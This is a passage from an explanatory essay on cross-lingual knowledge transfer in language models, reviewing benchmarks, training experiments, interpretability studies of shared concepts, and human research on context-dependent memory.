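English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, and tied for first for Grok-3. GPT-4o's result in Catalan is the most surprising. The web has far less Catalan than English, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. Moskvina and colleagues found that languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish tended to do better. They suggest that the way models split text into tokens may suit some languages more than others, but they didn't test this.

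People scored higher on the Japanese puzzles than on those in any other language, while the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people when answering the same Japanese puzzle three times. They repeatedly got the same puzzles wrong, so the problem was poor comprehension rather than unstable answers. The study covers only one narrow kind of sentence and required one-word answers, and all three models now have successors, so the ranking of languages may not hold for current chatbots.

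Weak command of a language explains little of the gap on ECLeKTic. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in both languages 34.5 percent of the time when it had to answer from memory, and 94.3 percent of the time when it also received the relevant Wikipedia passage. It could evidently understand nearly all of the questions and express the answers, but without the passage it often lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it.

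Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, ran a similar test with facts too recent for the models to have learned. They supplied two Wikipedia pages, one in English and one in another language, and only the non-English page contained the answer. GPT-5.5 and four other large models did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small models, with 8 billion weights each, did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. A more likely explanation than poor English is that the small models made less use of a page whose language didn't match the question. When the researchers changed the English page to contradict the other one, models tended to follow the page in the language of the question.

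Gaps between languages remain even when a model is given the text it needs to answer a question. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on passages with comparable content, and all five answered less well in some languages than in others. The most common change was from a correct answer to an incomplete one. The gap was smaller for passages that were probably in the models' training data, so memorisation doesn't seem to cause it. Missing details while reading would lower scores on almost any test, but it can't explain why a language's script matters for factual questions and not for mathematics.

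### Names in another script

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, try to separate transfer from command of the language. They ran five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo and fitted a regression to predict whether each answer was right. The regression included the model, the language the fact came from, and the model's score on a separate comprehension test in the language of the question. It also included whether the two languages were the same, belonged to the same family or shared a script.

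After these adjustments, asking in a different script from the source text lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points on MultiLoKo. Whether the two languages were in the same family made no detectable difference, and neither did asking in the original language. A model that read Spanish and Indonesian equally well would therefore answer a question about a fact from Spanish text roughly as accurately in Indonesian as in Spanish, but much less accurately in Korean.

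This is a correlation, and rare names complicate it. When a name has no accepted form in another script, translators may have to choose among several spellings, so some cross-script questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to the model. To test whether names were part of the problem, Bandarkar and colleagues began three models' reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. Compared with a similar opening without the name, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on cross-script questions from ECLeKTic and by 0.5 points on same-script questions. For one model, Qwen3-235B, the gap between the two kinds of question fell from 6.6 points to 4.1.

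*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect with Gemini 2.0 models. Putting the names back into their original form, while leaving the rest of each question in its new language, recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy. Some of that improvement may have come because a name in Hindi letters also indicates that the fact probably comes from Hindi text. Such a clue helps even without the name. In *ECLeKTic*, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from raised its success rate from 34.5 to 41.4 percent.

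Bandarkar and colleagues also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a translated name might originally have been. Qwen3-30B's score on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1 to 18.9 percent, and most of the improvement came on cross-script questions and in languages with less training text. The gain is small, but the method supplies no answers to the test questions, so at least some of those answers must already have been in the weights.

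When a model fails to match names, it has therefore stored the fact but doesn't retrieve it. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest the same, since reasoning cut its gap on facts from 13.3 to 6.4 points and can't add facts to the weights. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* reports that exploring a question through several languages improved recall in every model tested. But a name doesn't always need to appear in the training data in the script of the question. Gemini answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in India, correctly in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

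### Invented facts in two languages

Tests of finished chatbots can't show how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, or in which languages. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) controls both by training models from scratch on text that includes 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. For each fact, the researchers prepared many differently worded documents in each language, along with multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training.

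They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. A group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, which gives 16 combinations. Some facts appeared only in English, some only in Arabic, some in both and some in neither. After training, the researchers measured accuracy in language A and fitted the equation

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, and α is the accuracy for facts that never appeared. β_A is the gain in accuracy from each exposure in language A, the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from each exposure in language B. The last term, ε, covers everything else. The score for transfer from B to A is

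score = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100 means that reading about a fact in the other language helps as much as reading about it in the language of the question. A score of 0 means it doesn't help at all.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model correctly answers 30 percent of English questions about facts it has never seen. For facts it has seen 100 times in English, it correctly answers 50 percent, a gain of 0.2 points per exposure. For facts it has seen 100 times in Arabic and never in English, it correctly answers 32 percent, a gain of 0.02 points per exposure. The score is 100 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 10, so ten Arabic documents improve the model's English answers about as much as one English document does. Gaber and colleagues calculate the score in both directions and report the average.

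Their English–Arabic model with 360 million weights scored 0.9 percent. At that rate, it takes about 110 documents in the other language to match one in the language of the question. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9 percent. An English–Arabic model with 7 billion weights scored 5.9 percent, but it still needed about 17 documents in the other language to match one in the language of the question.

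These percentages aren't comparable with those from ECLeKTic. A score of 0.9 percent describes the value of one exposure, not the share of questions a model can answer about facts from documents in the other language. A model could still answer questions about a fact that appears in thousands of foreign documents. The straight line is also a simplification, because accuracy rises quickly over the first exposures and then levels off. The researchers tried a method that allows for this curve but found the linear version more informative.

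They then tried two existing remedies on the smaller English–Arabic model, but neither made much difference. Replacing some words in the training text with their translations produced a score of 2.2 percent. Adding a training penalty that pushes the internal states for equivalent passages closer together produced 2.5 percent.

### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script, vocabulary and subject matter. To remove these differences, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, for example, token 500 in the first copy becomes token 66,036 in the second. Each sentence has the same words in the same order in both copies, but the copies share no token numbers.

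The score was −2.6 percent, which amounts to no transfer, since Gaber and colleagues attribute scores slightly below zero to measurement noise. A model with 7 billion weights scored −1.5 percent, and using exactly the same ordinary text for both copies gave −0.1 percent, so different token numbers were enough to prevent transfer.

The model uses a token's number to look up the token's first vector, or embedding, so the two copies of "bicycle" begin with unrelated random embeddings. Nothing in the training task directly rewards the model for making them similar. After training, the embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall structure, and a linear transformation could largely align them. But the model had not aligned them itself, so what it learned about a bicycle in one copy had no effect on the other.

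The researchers then forced the copies to share part of each embedding. When matching tokens shared 20 percent of the numbers in their embeddings, the score was 8.6 percent. It rose to 82.7 percent when they shared half, and approached 100 percent as the sharing became complete. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that were free to change, training partly undid the match, and the score was 78.6 percent.

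For real languages, Gaber and colleagues propose replacing each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary while keeping Arabic grammar and word order. One sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". A program can convert the text in both directions, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic. The method raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9 to 12.6 percent and the English–Russian score from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. In the larger English–Arabic model, the score only about doubled, from 5.9 to 12.5 percent. The converted text also uses about 30 percent more tokens than the original Arabic.

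Sharing tokens helps only if the tokens mean the same thing in both languages. When the replacement words came from a shuffled dictionary, the score for English and Arabic was only 3.0 percent, and when the Arabic words were instead spelled in Latin letters, it was −0.3 percent. Shared tokens may also explain why script matters so much on ECLeKTic. A name is often spelled the same way in Spanish and Indonesian, so texts in both languages can use the same tokens for it, but Korean texts write it in a different script.

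Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent sharing, but they are clearly not the only obstacle between real languages. Even with shared English words, an Arabic document was worth only about 18 percent as much as an English one for answering questions in English, and an English document was worth only about 7 percent as much as an Arabic one for answering questions in Arabic. Gaber and colleagues suggest that dictionary errors and differences in grammar explain part of the remaining gap.

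The two copies of English are also an unusually hard case, since they have no tokens in common and no text contains both. Real multilingual text includes shared numerals, brand names and passages that mix languages. The small models in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that carried facts from one invented language to another had shared names to help them. The experiment with the two copies shows that training doesn't guarantee any sharing between languages, even when their structure is identical. It doesn't show that large chatbots share as little, because they train on much more text, with many more such links.

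### Taking facts out of Persian

A correct answer in Persian may look like transfer from English when the model learned the fact from Persian text. Oji, Braun and colleagues tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) by removing facts from a model's training data. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian, and asked it about 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each question, the model chose from five similar answers. They then repeated the Persian training with different sentences removed.

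| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Complete | 46.6 |
| Random sentences removed, facts left in | 47.2 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 |
| All sentences mentioning the subject removed | 32.4 |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 28.0 |

With no Persian training at all, the model scored 26.0 percent, which is the realistic baseline. Training on the complete Persian text raised the score by 20.6 points. When the researchers removed every sentence about the subjects, the gain was only 6.4 points, so about two thirds of the model's apparent knowledge in Persian depended on those sentences. Removing a similar amount of other text did not lower the score.

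The model could apparently still piece a fact together from the surrounding text when only the sentences that stated it directly were removed. ECLeKTic may have a similar problem, because it uses the absence of a Wikipedia article as a sign that a fact is rare in a language. A model could learn the fact from scattered mentions elsewhere in that language, and the test would wrongly count this as transfer from another language.

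Some knowledge transferred from English. After every sentence about the subjects was removed, the model answered correctly in Persian for 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 percent of those it didn't. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred at all, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions transferred about half the time. This put facts about Iran at a particular disadvantage, because their subjects were typically several hundred times rarer in the English text than the subjects of the other facts.

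Oji and colleagues conclude that the model transfers only a small part of its knowledge between languages. This suggests that most of the facts were never shared, but the experiment can't fully rule out a problem with names. Removing every mention of a person also removed the Persian spelling of that person's name, so the model may have stored a usable fact but failed to connect it to the name in the question. To test this, the researchers used the neutral sentences to put the names back without the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0 percent, perhaps because the sentences were repetitive and taught the model to associate the names with empty phrases. The model was also small, at 572 million weights, and the study covered only one pair of languages with different scripts.

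### Answers that vary between tries

Piratla and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that much of the gap comes from variation in a model's answers rather than missing knowledge. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti began, it confidently gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers were spread over many years, but their average was close to 1992. If the model had been unable to use the Hindi fact at all, those answers would probably have centred on an unrelated year.

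In their mathematical account, each possible answer k has a score z_k, and the model gives that answer with a probability proportional to exp(αz_k). A larger α puts more of the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Suppose 1992 has a score of 1 and three other years have scores of 0. If α is 4 in Hindi, the model answers 1992 about 95 percent of the time. If α is 2 in Hebrew, it answers 1992 only about 71 percent of the time. The gap is 24 points even though 1992 has the highest score in both languages.

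Researchers can test this account by asking the model the same question ten times in each language and taking the most common answer. If the model's most likely answer is 1992 in both languages, this will almost always produce 1992 in both, and the gap will nearly vanish. If its most likely answer in Hebrew is 1986, repeating the question will only make the disagreement clearer.

Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining more answers shrank the differences between languages. By their estimate, a model's most frequent answer was the same across languages for about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions and 95 percent of the questions in a multiple-choice test that mixed languages. The more consistently a model answered in the original language, the more often it gave the same answer in the others. Where the most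 frequent answers matched, the model had the fact but didn't recall it reliably.

But those percentages apply to all the questions, including ones that a model got right in every language or wrong in every language. If the total gap is less than 10 points, the remaining 10 percent of questions could account for most of it. The Kreeda Bharti example is also less clear than it seems. With the temperature at zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, Gemini's answer was 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the setting. Even so, an average near 1992 doesn't show that 1992 was the model's most likely answer.

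Piratla and colleagues found further support by showing models each question together with five translations, none in the script of the original. The share of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9 to 54.8 percent for GPT-5 and from 23.7 to 35.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The extra translations may make answers steadier, as they argue, but they also provide several spellings of an unfamiliar name, so the improvement fits the explanation based on names equally well. Both explanations could be true, because a model that only partly recognises a name may well favour the right answer weakly.

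Inconsistent answers could also result from learning a fact separately in each language. If a fact appeared thousands of times in a model's Hindi training text but only a handful of times in its Hebrew text, the model might answer consistently in Hindi and inconsistently in Hebrew. Its most common answer could still be the same in both, even if nothing had transferred between the languages. Piratla and colleagues say the cause of the extra variation is unclear, and tests of commercial chatbots can't identify it without access to the training data. Repeating the ten-answer test on models trained with invented facts, like those of Gaber and colleagues, could show whether answers are still inconsistent when a fact has appeared in only one language.

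## Do models use the same internal concepts in different languages?

Experiments that look inside language models mostly suggest that they share concepts across languages. For everyday words and basic grammar, the middle layers of the models researchers have examined use much the same internal states whatever the language, and inserting a state taken from one language can change the answer in another. In models trained mainly on English, these states are closer to English than to other languages. Shared states also don't guarantee that a model can retrieve every fact in every language, so it may give a date correctly in Hindi but not in Hebrew.

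### Reading the middle layers as words

A model normally predicts a token using only the vector h from its last layer. It scores each token t in its vocabulary by taking the dot product u_t · h, where u_t is a stored vector for that token. This means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. The logit lens does the same calculation with vectors from earlier layers, which have the same number of entries, to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

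Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate "fleur" (flower). Every answer was a single token in both Chinese and English, so the researchers could read the probability of each version directly.

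In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave no recognisable answer. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The same happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

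Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space", where the state for a flower happens to lie nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They don't conclude that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the lens shows only part of each vector. Suppose h = a + b, where b is at right angles to every token's vector u_t. Then u_t · b = 0 for every token, so the scores depend only on a, and the lens can't detect b. No part of Llama-2's vectors is perfectly hidden in this way, but much of their content is close to it. By the researchers' measure, the middle-layer vectors were only about 20 percent as closely aligned with the token vectors as the token vectors are with one another.

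### Swapping states between two runs

A model's internal state can carry information that the rest of the model ignores. Researchers therefore change the state, as in the Othello study, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the state helps cause the answer.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. In one run, the smallest Llama-2 model was translating the German word for "book" into Italian. In the other, it was translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the German prompt into the same place in the French one, at a single layer, and the model's answer depended on which layer they chose.

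| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied vector evidently encoded the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet what to name. An answer's language and subject can therefore vary separately.

This result still allows for a model that has one state for the German "book" and an unrelated one for the French "book", with a separate route from each to Italian. Dumas and colleagues tested that possibility by averaging. If the state for a word is a sum z_C + z_ℓ, with one part for the concept and another for the language, then the average over k languages is

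z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

and the concept survives intact. If each language has its own unrelated code, averaging should ruin it, much as averaging five telephone numbers gives a number that reaches nobody. They averaged the states for the same word from five prompts, each with a different pair of languages, and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

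The averaging result also held for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and for models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Aya families. Llama-2 could also define the word from averaged states about as well as from the word itself.

This is strong evidence against a separate code for each language. It doesn't show that the states are identical, since averaging them would also work if they were merely close together. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple words with obvious translations, not terms like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Balashov (2025) adds in *Translation in the Wild* that patching may introduce artefacts, so it doesn't prove that a model passes through the same states in ordinary use.

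### Grammar in 23 languages

Patching a whole vector moves everything in it at once. Looking at single numbers in the vector is no better, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. In one small model, the same number reacted to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites each vector as a sum of more specific parts, called features:

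x = b + Σ f_i(x) v_i + ε

Here x is the model's vector, b is a constant, and each v_i is a fixed direction that represents one feature. f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and ε is the error left over. The network is trained to reproduce x closely while leaving most features at zero. If a feature is active almost only on plural nouns, it may be the model's way of representing the plural.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained such networks on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, which had learned from mostly English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They also trained probes, like those in the Othello study, to detect categories such as gender, number and tense in each language, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same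 across languages. One was influential in all 15 of the studied languages that mark grammatical gender.

The researchers then removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. For Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 percent, close to guessing. Two languages is a low bar for calling a feature multilingual, but accuracy still fell to 64 percent when they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features. Llama 3 shared about as much between languages as Aya did, so a balanced mix of training languages doesn't seem necessary for this sharing.

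A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a past-tense feature, for example, could turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. These changes rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. But for some categories, changing one feature often wasn't enough to change the output. The researchers also usually had to push features far beyond their natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

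Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a different method to study English and Chinese. They also found evidence that models handle the same grammatical process in both languages with the same internal circuit, a group of connected components that does one job.

### The opposite of "small"

In a 2025 experiment that Balashov describes, researchers at Anthropic looked for features shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot. They asked it to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting a more readable network for some of the original model's components. This lets them graph which features activate which others on the way to an answer.

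The graphs for the three languages looked very similar. One group of features represented smallness, another represented the task of finding an opposite, and a third represented the language of the text. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about how the original works, so the team tested it by editing features in Claude itself. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the English answer changed to "little". When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it changed to "cold". When they replaced the English-language features with Chinese ones, Claude answered the English question with the Chinese word for "big".

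The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. A stored link between "small" and its translations can't easily explain this, because Claude applied the same operation to a different word and gave the right answer in each language. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to about six times their natural strength, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

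The team also compared the features that were active when Claude read whole paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese. This suggests that sharing increases with model size, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a common fault, in which a chatbot switches languages partway through an answer. The study identifies small groups of neurons that help a model keep to the intended language, and concludes that writing in many languages depends on two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning. This fits the separation that Dumas and colleagues found, and it explains how an answer can change language but stay on topic.

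### English as a hidden pivot

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the shared states are really English words. Some evidence supports this. In Claude, the features for expressing "big" have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, and the Anthropic team describes English as the default output. In work discussed in the blog post *do language models think in english*, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar used three techniques to test whether models favour English internally and found evidence that they do.

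But the lean towards English depends on the training text. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, compared Llama-2 with BLOOM, a model whose training text was only 31.3 percent English. When they asked questions in Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly English in Llama-2's middle layers, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other Latin-alphabet languages in BLOOM's. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this directly by varying the proportion of English in the training text, and reports that the mix of languages shapes a model's internal representations.

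Even if a model translated every question into English, that wouldn't show that it lacked understanding. The dispute about Swahili would then be about whether the model understands English. The critics' argument from performance gaps would also be weaker, because a wrong answer in Swahili could come from a poor translation into or out of English.

### How models learn to translate

A sceptic could also argue that shared states merely reflect how people have translated words. A model trained on many texts that pair "flower" with its Chinese equivalent could give the two words similar vectors without having a concept of a flower.

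Balashov reviews the best evidence for this, a study by Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues of the training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Google hadn't trained PaLM specifically to translate. Only 0.34 percent of its training passages contained a sentence with its translation, but these passages yielded more than 30 million translated pairs, linking English with 44 other languages. To check the pairs' quality, the researchers trained an ordinary translation program on 3.3 million of the French–English ones. It scored 37 to 38 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 41 when they trained it on a standard collection of 40 million pairs.

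Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM with the translated pairs removed. A model with 1 billion weights lost about 7.4 BLEU points when translating into English, while one with 8 billion lost 2 or 3. Translated text helped both models learn to translate, but the larger one depended on it less.

Balashov proposes that models learn from two sources. "Local" learning uses translations that appear close together, such as an English paragraph followed by the same paragraph in Spanish. "Global" learning uses separate texts about the same things. An English article about climate change and a German one about "Klimawandel" mention many of the same names, dates and events, and a model can predict both better if it applies what it learned from one to the other. The two kinds of learning would reinforce each other, because each adjustment of the weights draws on a batch of many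 passages. A single translated sentence could help the model match German and English words it had already learned from thousands of separate texts.

Balashov sets out ways to test this hypothesis. If it is right, removing translated pairs should matter less as models grow. Models should also translate common idioms with stock equivalents but explain or paraphrase new metaphors, for which they have no example to copy. Small experiments suggest that global learning can start only if the languages have something in common. Models trained separately on several artificial languages for Othello moves didn't develop common states until the researchers added tokens that the languages shared. This is consistent with the finding that learning didn't transfer between two copies of English with different token numbers.

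The objection about translated text is therefore a good reason not to treat shared states as proof that a model discovered the same meaning independently in each language, but it is less convincing as an explanation of everything those states do. A model can learn from translated sentences that two words correspond, but this doesn't explain why editing an "opposite" feature should also work on a word for heat. People who learn a language from a bilingual vocabulary list also start with translated pairs, and we don't conclude that they have no concepts behind the words. Leino and Tiedemann's finding that extra translated text barely changed how well internal states lined up also counts against the objection.

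### When is a shared vector a concept?

A shared state might still not be a concept. The working definition of conceptual understanding requires a state to stand for something and to guide answers across different wordings and new situations. The patching experiments show that the state for "book" guides answers in several languages. They provide less evidence about new situations, because translating or defining a common noun is a very familiar task.

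The labels are also uncertain, because people choose them after looking at examples. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that a model's categories may differ from those of the people who interpret its features. A "plural" feature might only track which word endings tend to follow, which would be enough to change "was" to "were". The Claude experiment is better evidence of a concept, because the features for "small", "hot" and "opposite" could be recombined with predictable results, but it covered only a few words. None of this work settles whether the concepts are grounded, because it didn't test whether the state for a lemon had any connection to lemons beyond the training text.

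Sharing more between languages isn't always better, either. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and the same noun can have different genders in closely related languages. The survey answers about knowing how to ski suggest that even a standard translation can express a different concept. In that case, a model that used the same internal state for both languages would answer consistently but misrepresent at least one of them.

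### Where a fact gets lost

If models share so many concepts between languages, their trouble with facts needs explaining. Sun, Huang and colleagues ask in *Bridging the Language Gap* whether the facts are missing or merely inaccessible. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, a model must recognise the name "Canada", work out that the question is about a capital, find "Ottawa", and express that in Chinese. It can share the concept of a capital city between languages and still fail at any of the other steps.

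Wang and colleagues traced this process using 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages per model. They compared a model's internal states for three kinds of question pairs: the same question in two languages, questions about the capitals of two different countries, and questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language. At around layer 9 of Llama-2's 32 layers, the states for different relations became less similar, while the states for two different capitals remained almost as similar as those for the same capital. The model had apparently encoded that the question was about a capital, in a form shared across languages, before it computed which capital.

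Between layers 12 and 28, the correct answer became steadily more likely, and after that the model switched to the language of the question. In the Canadian example, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese, so the correct answer was lost during the switch to Chinese. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy and consistency with a shortcut that bypasses the final layers' calculations, which supports their view that those layers were causing errors.

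*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures happened earlier. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on facts such as countries' religions and musicians' instruments. Out of every 100 questions analysed, the model answered about 21 correctly. In another 17, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the final answer was wrong. In the remaining 62, the correct answer never ranked first, even in English. The model may not have known some of those facts in any language, so 62 is an upper limit on the number it knew but failed to retrieve.

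To test whether the model could do better, they added two vectors to its internal states. The first was the difference between its average state when translating a word and its average state when answering a factual question. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that the model successfully converted from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. The second was its average state after seeing five worked examples of factual questions. Adding it near the start helped the model retrieve more answers. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language.

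The same two vectors were used for ten kinds of fact and five languages, so they couldn't have supplied the individual answers. The answers must have come from the model's weights, which means many of the facts were stored there but inaccessible. Showing the model five worked examples helped even more than the vector that Lu and colleagues derived from them.

Recognising the name is the least understood step, even though the larger gaps between scripts suggest that it matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues didn't explore it, partly because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. They also used facts about countries, animals and well-known people, whose names probably appear in a model's training data in many languages. For an obscure organisation such as Kreeda Bharti, a model may link the founding date to the Hindi spelling of the name but only weakly, if at all, to the Hebrew one.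 A shared concept of "founding date" can't make up for that, because the model also has to identify the organisation.

A weak link need not block the fact completely. Piratla and colleagues worked out how much a loss of confidence between languages would matter if the most likely answer stayed the same. Let p be the probability of that answer in the original language, m the number of possible answers, and γ the strength of the model's preferences in the new language as a fraction of their original strength. The probability of the same answer in the new language is then at least

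1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^γ)

If there are ten possible answers and the model's preferences among them are half as strong in Hebrew as in Hindi, a fact it gives 99 percent of the time in Hindi would still appear at least 77 percent of the time in Hebrew. A fact it gives 90 percent of the time in Hindi would appear at least 50 percent of the time. A modest difference between how often a model gives two facts in one language can therefore become a large difference in another, even though both facts are stored in the same weights. The formula doesn't apply if the model fails to recognise the name, because its most likely answer may then be about something else.

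## Does human memory depend on the language of the question?

Human memory depends on the language of the question, but more for some kinds of memory than for others. The effect is clearest when several memories or answers would be acceptable, because the language influences which one comes to mind. When a question has only one right answer, there is less evidence and the results conflict. Bilingual people plainly understand both of their languages, which makes them a useful comparison for language models. But most experiments on bilingual recall tested only a few dozen people, and the only replication on record of the most famous experiment on memory and context, which did not involve language, failed to reproduce its result.

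### Stored memories and the cues that reach them

A person can have a memory and still be unable to recall it. If you can't think of an actor's name but know it at once when a friend says it, the name was in your memory all along. Psychologists therefore distinguish between whether a memory is stored and whether a given cue can bring it to mind. A cue is anything that prompts recall, such as a question, a smell or the first letter of a name. Someone who can't answer a question may have lost the memory or may just need a better cue.

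Recognising a word is usually easier than recalling it, but Tulving describes a case of the reverse in *When is recall higher than recognition?*. Sixteen people studied 48 pairs of words until they had completed the whole list twice without error. In a recognition test, they then failed to identify about 10 percent of the second words. For those words, the first word of the pair had been a better cue than the word itself.

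In 1973 Tulving and Thomson set out the principle of encoding specificity, which is that a cue works well if it matches what the person stored along with the memory when it was formed, or encoded. This can include the surroundings. Context-dependent memory is better recall when the surroundings match those at learning. *Context-dependent memory in the real world* gives the example of a song that brings back moments when it was playing in the background.

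The idea is much older than the experiments. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, retell John Locke's story of a young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk in it. Afterwards he could dance well only if that trunk, or another one, stood in the same spot.

### Word lists on land and underwater

Godden and Baddeley tested the idea on sixteen divers, most of them at open-water sites near Oban in Scotland. Each diver heard a list of 36 unrelated words twice, either sitting at the water's edge or about six metres underwater. The divers then copied out digits, which stopped them from holding the last few words in mind. Four minutes later, they wrote down the words they could remember, either in the same place or in the other one. Every diver did all four combinations of places, with a different list each time.

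| Where they learned the words | Words recalled on land | Words recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

To measure the effect of matching places, one can subtract the average of the two mismatched scores from the average of the two matched ones:

m = (S_LL + S_UU − S_LU − S_UL) / 2

Here S_LU is the score for words learned on land and recalled underwater, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The result is (13.5 + 11.4 − 8.6 − 8.4) / 2, or almost four words. This calculation cancels out any general advantage of one place. If divers heard the words better on land, for example, S_LL and S_LU would rise by the same amount, and m would not change. Studies of bilingual memory need the same four combinations, because most people know one of their languages better than the other.

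Climbing in or out of the water could have distracted the divers and made them forget. In a second experiment, other divers learned and recalled words on land on two days, and on one of those days they swam and dived between learning and recall. They recalled 8.7 words on that day and 8.4 on the other, so the disruption doesn't seem to have made them forget.

However, the score of 8.4 came from the same lists and much the same procedure that had produced 13.5 in the first experiment. Godden and Baddeley suggest that there was more background noise this time and that the volunteers were less used to being tested. The difference between the two groups was larger than the effect of changing places, which shows how much these scores can vary. It doesn't account for the first result, though, because the same people had done all four combinations.

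Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the experiment with sixteen divers in Amsterdam and found that they recalled words no better in the place where they had learned them. Divers who had learned words on land recalled about as many in either place. Those who had learned them underwater did better on land, the opposite of what encoding specificity predicts. In a 2022 addendum, Murre corrected the statistical analysis and found that the combination of learning and recall places had a significant effect, but the pattern was still quite different from the original one.

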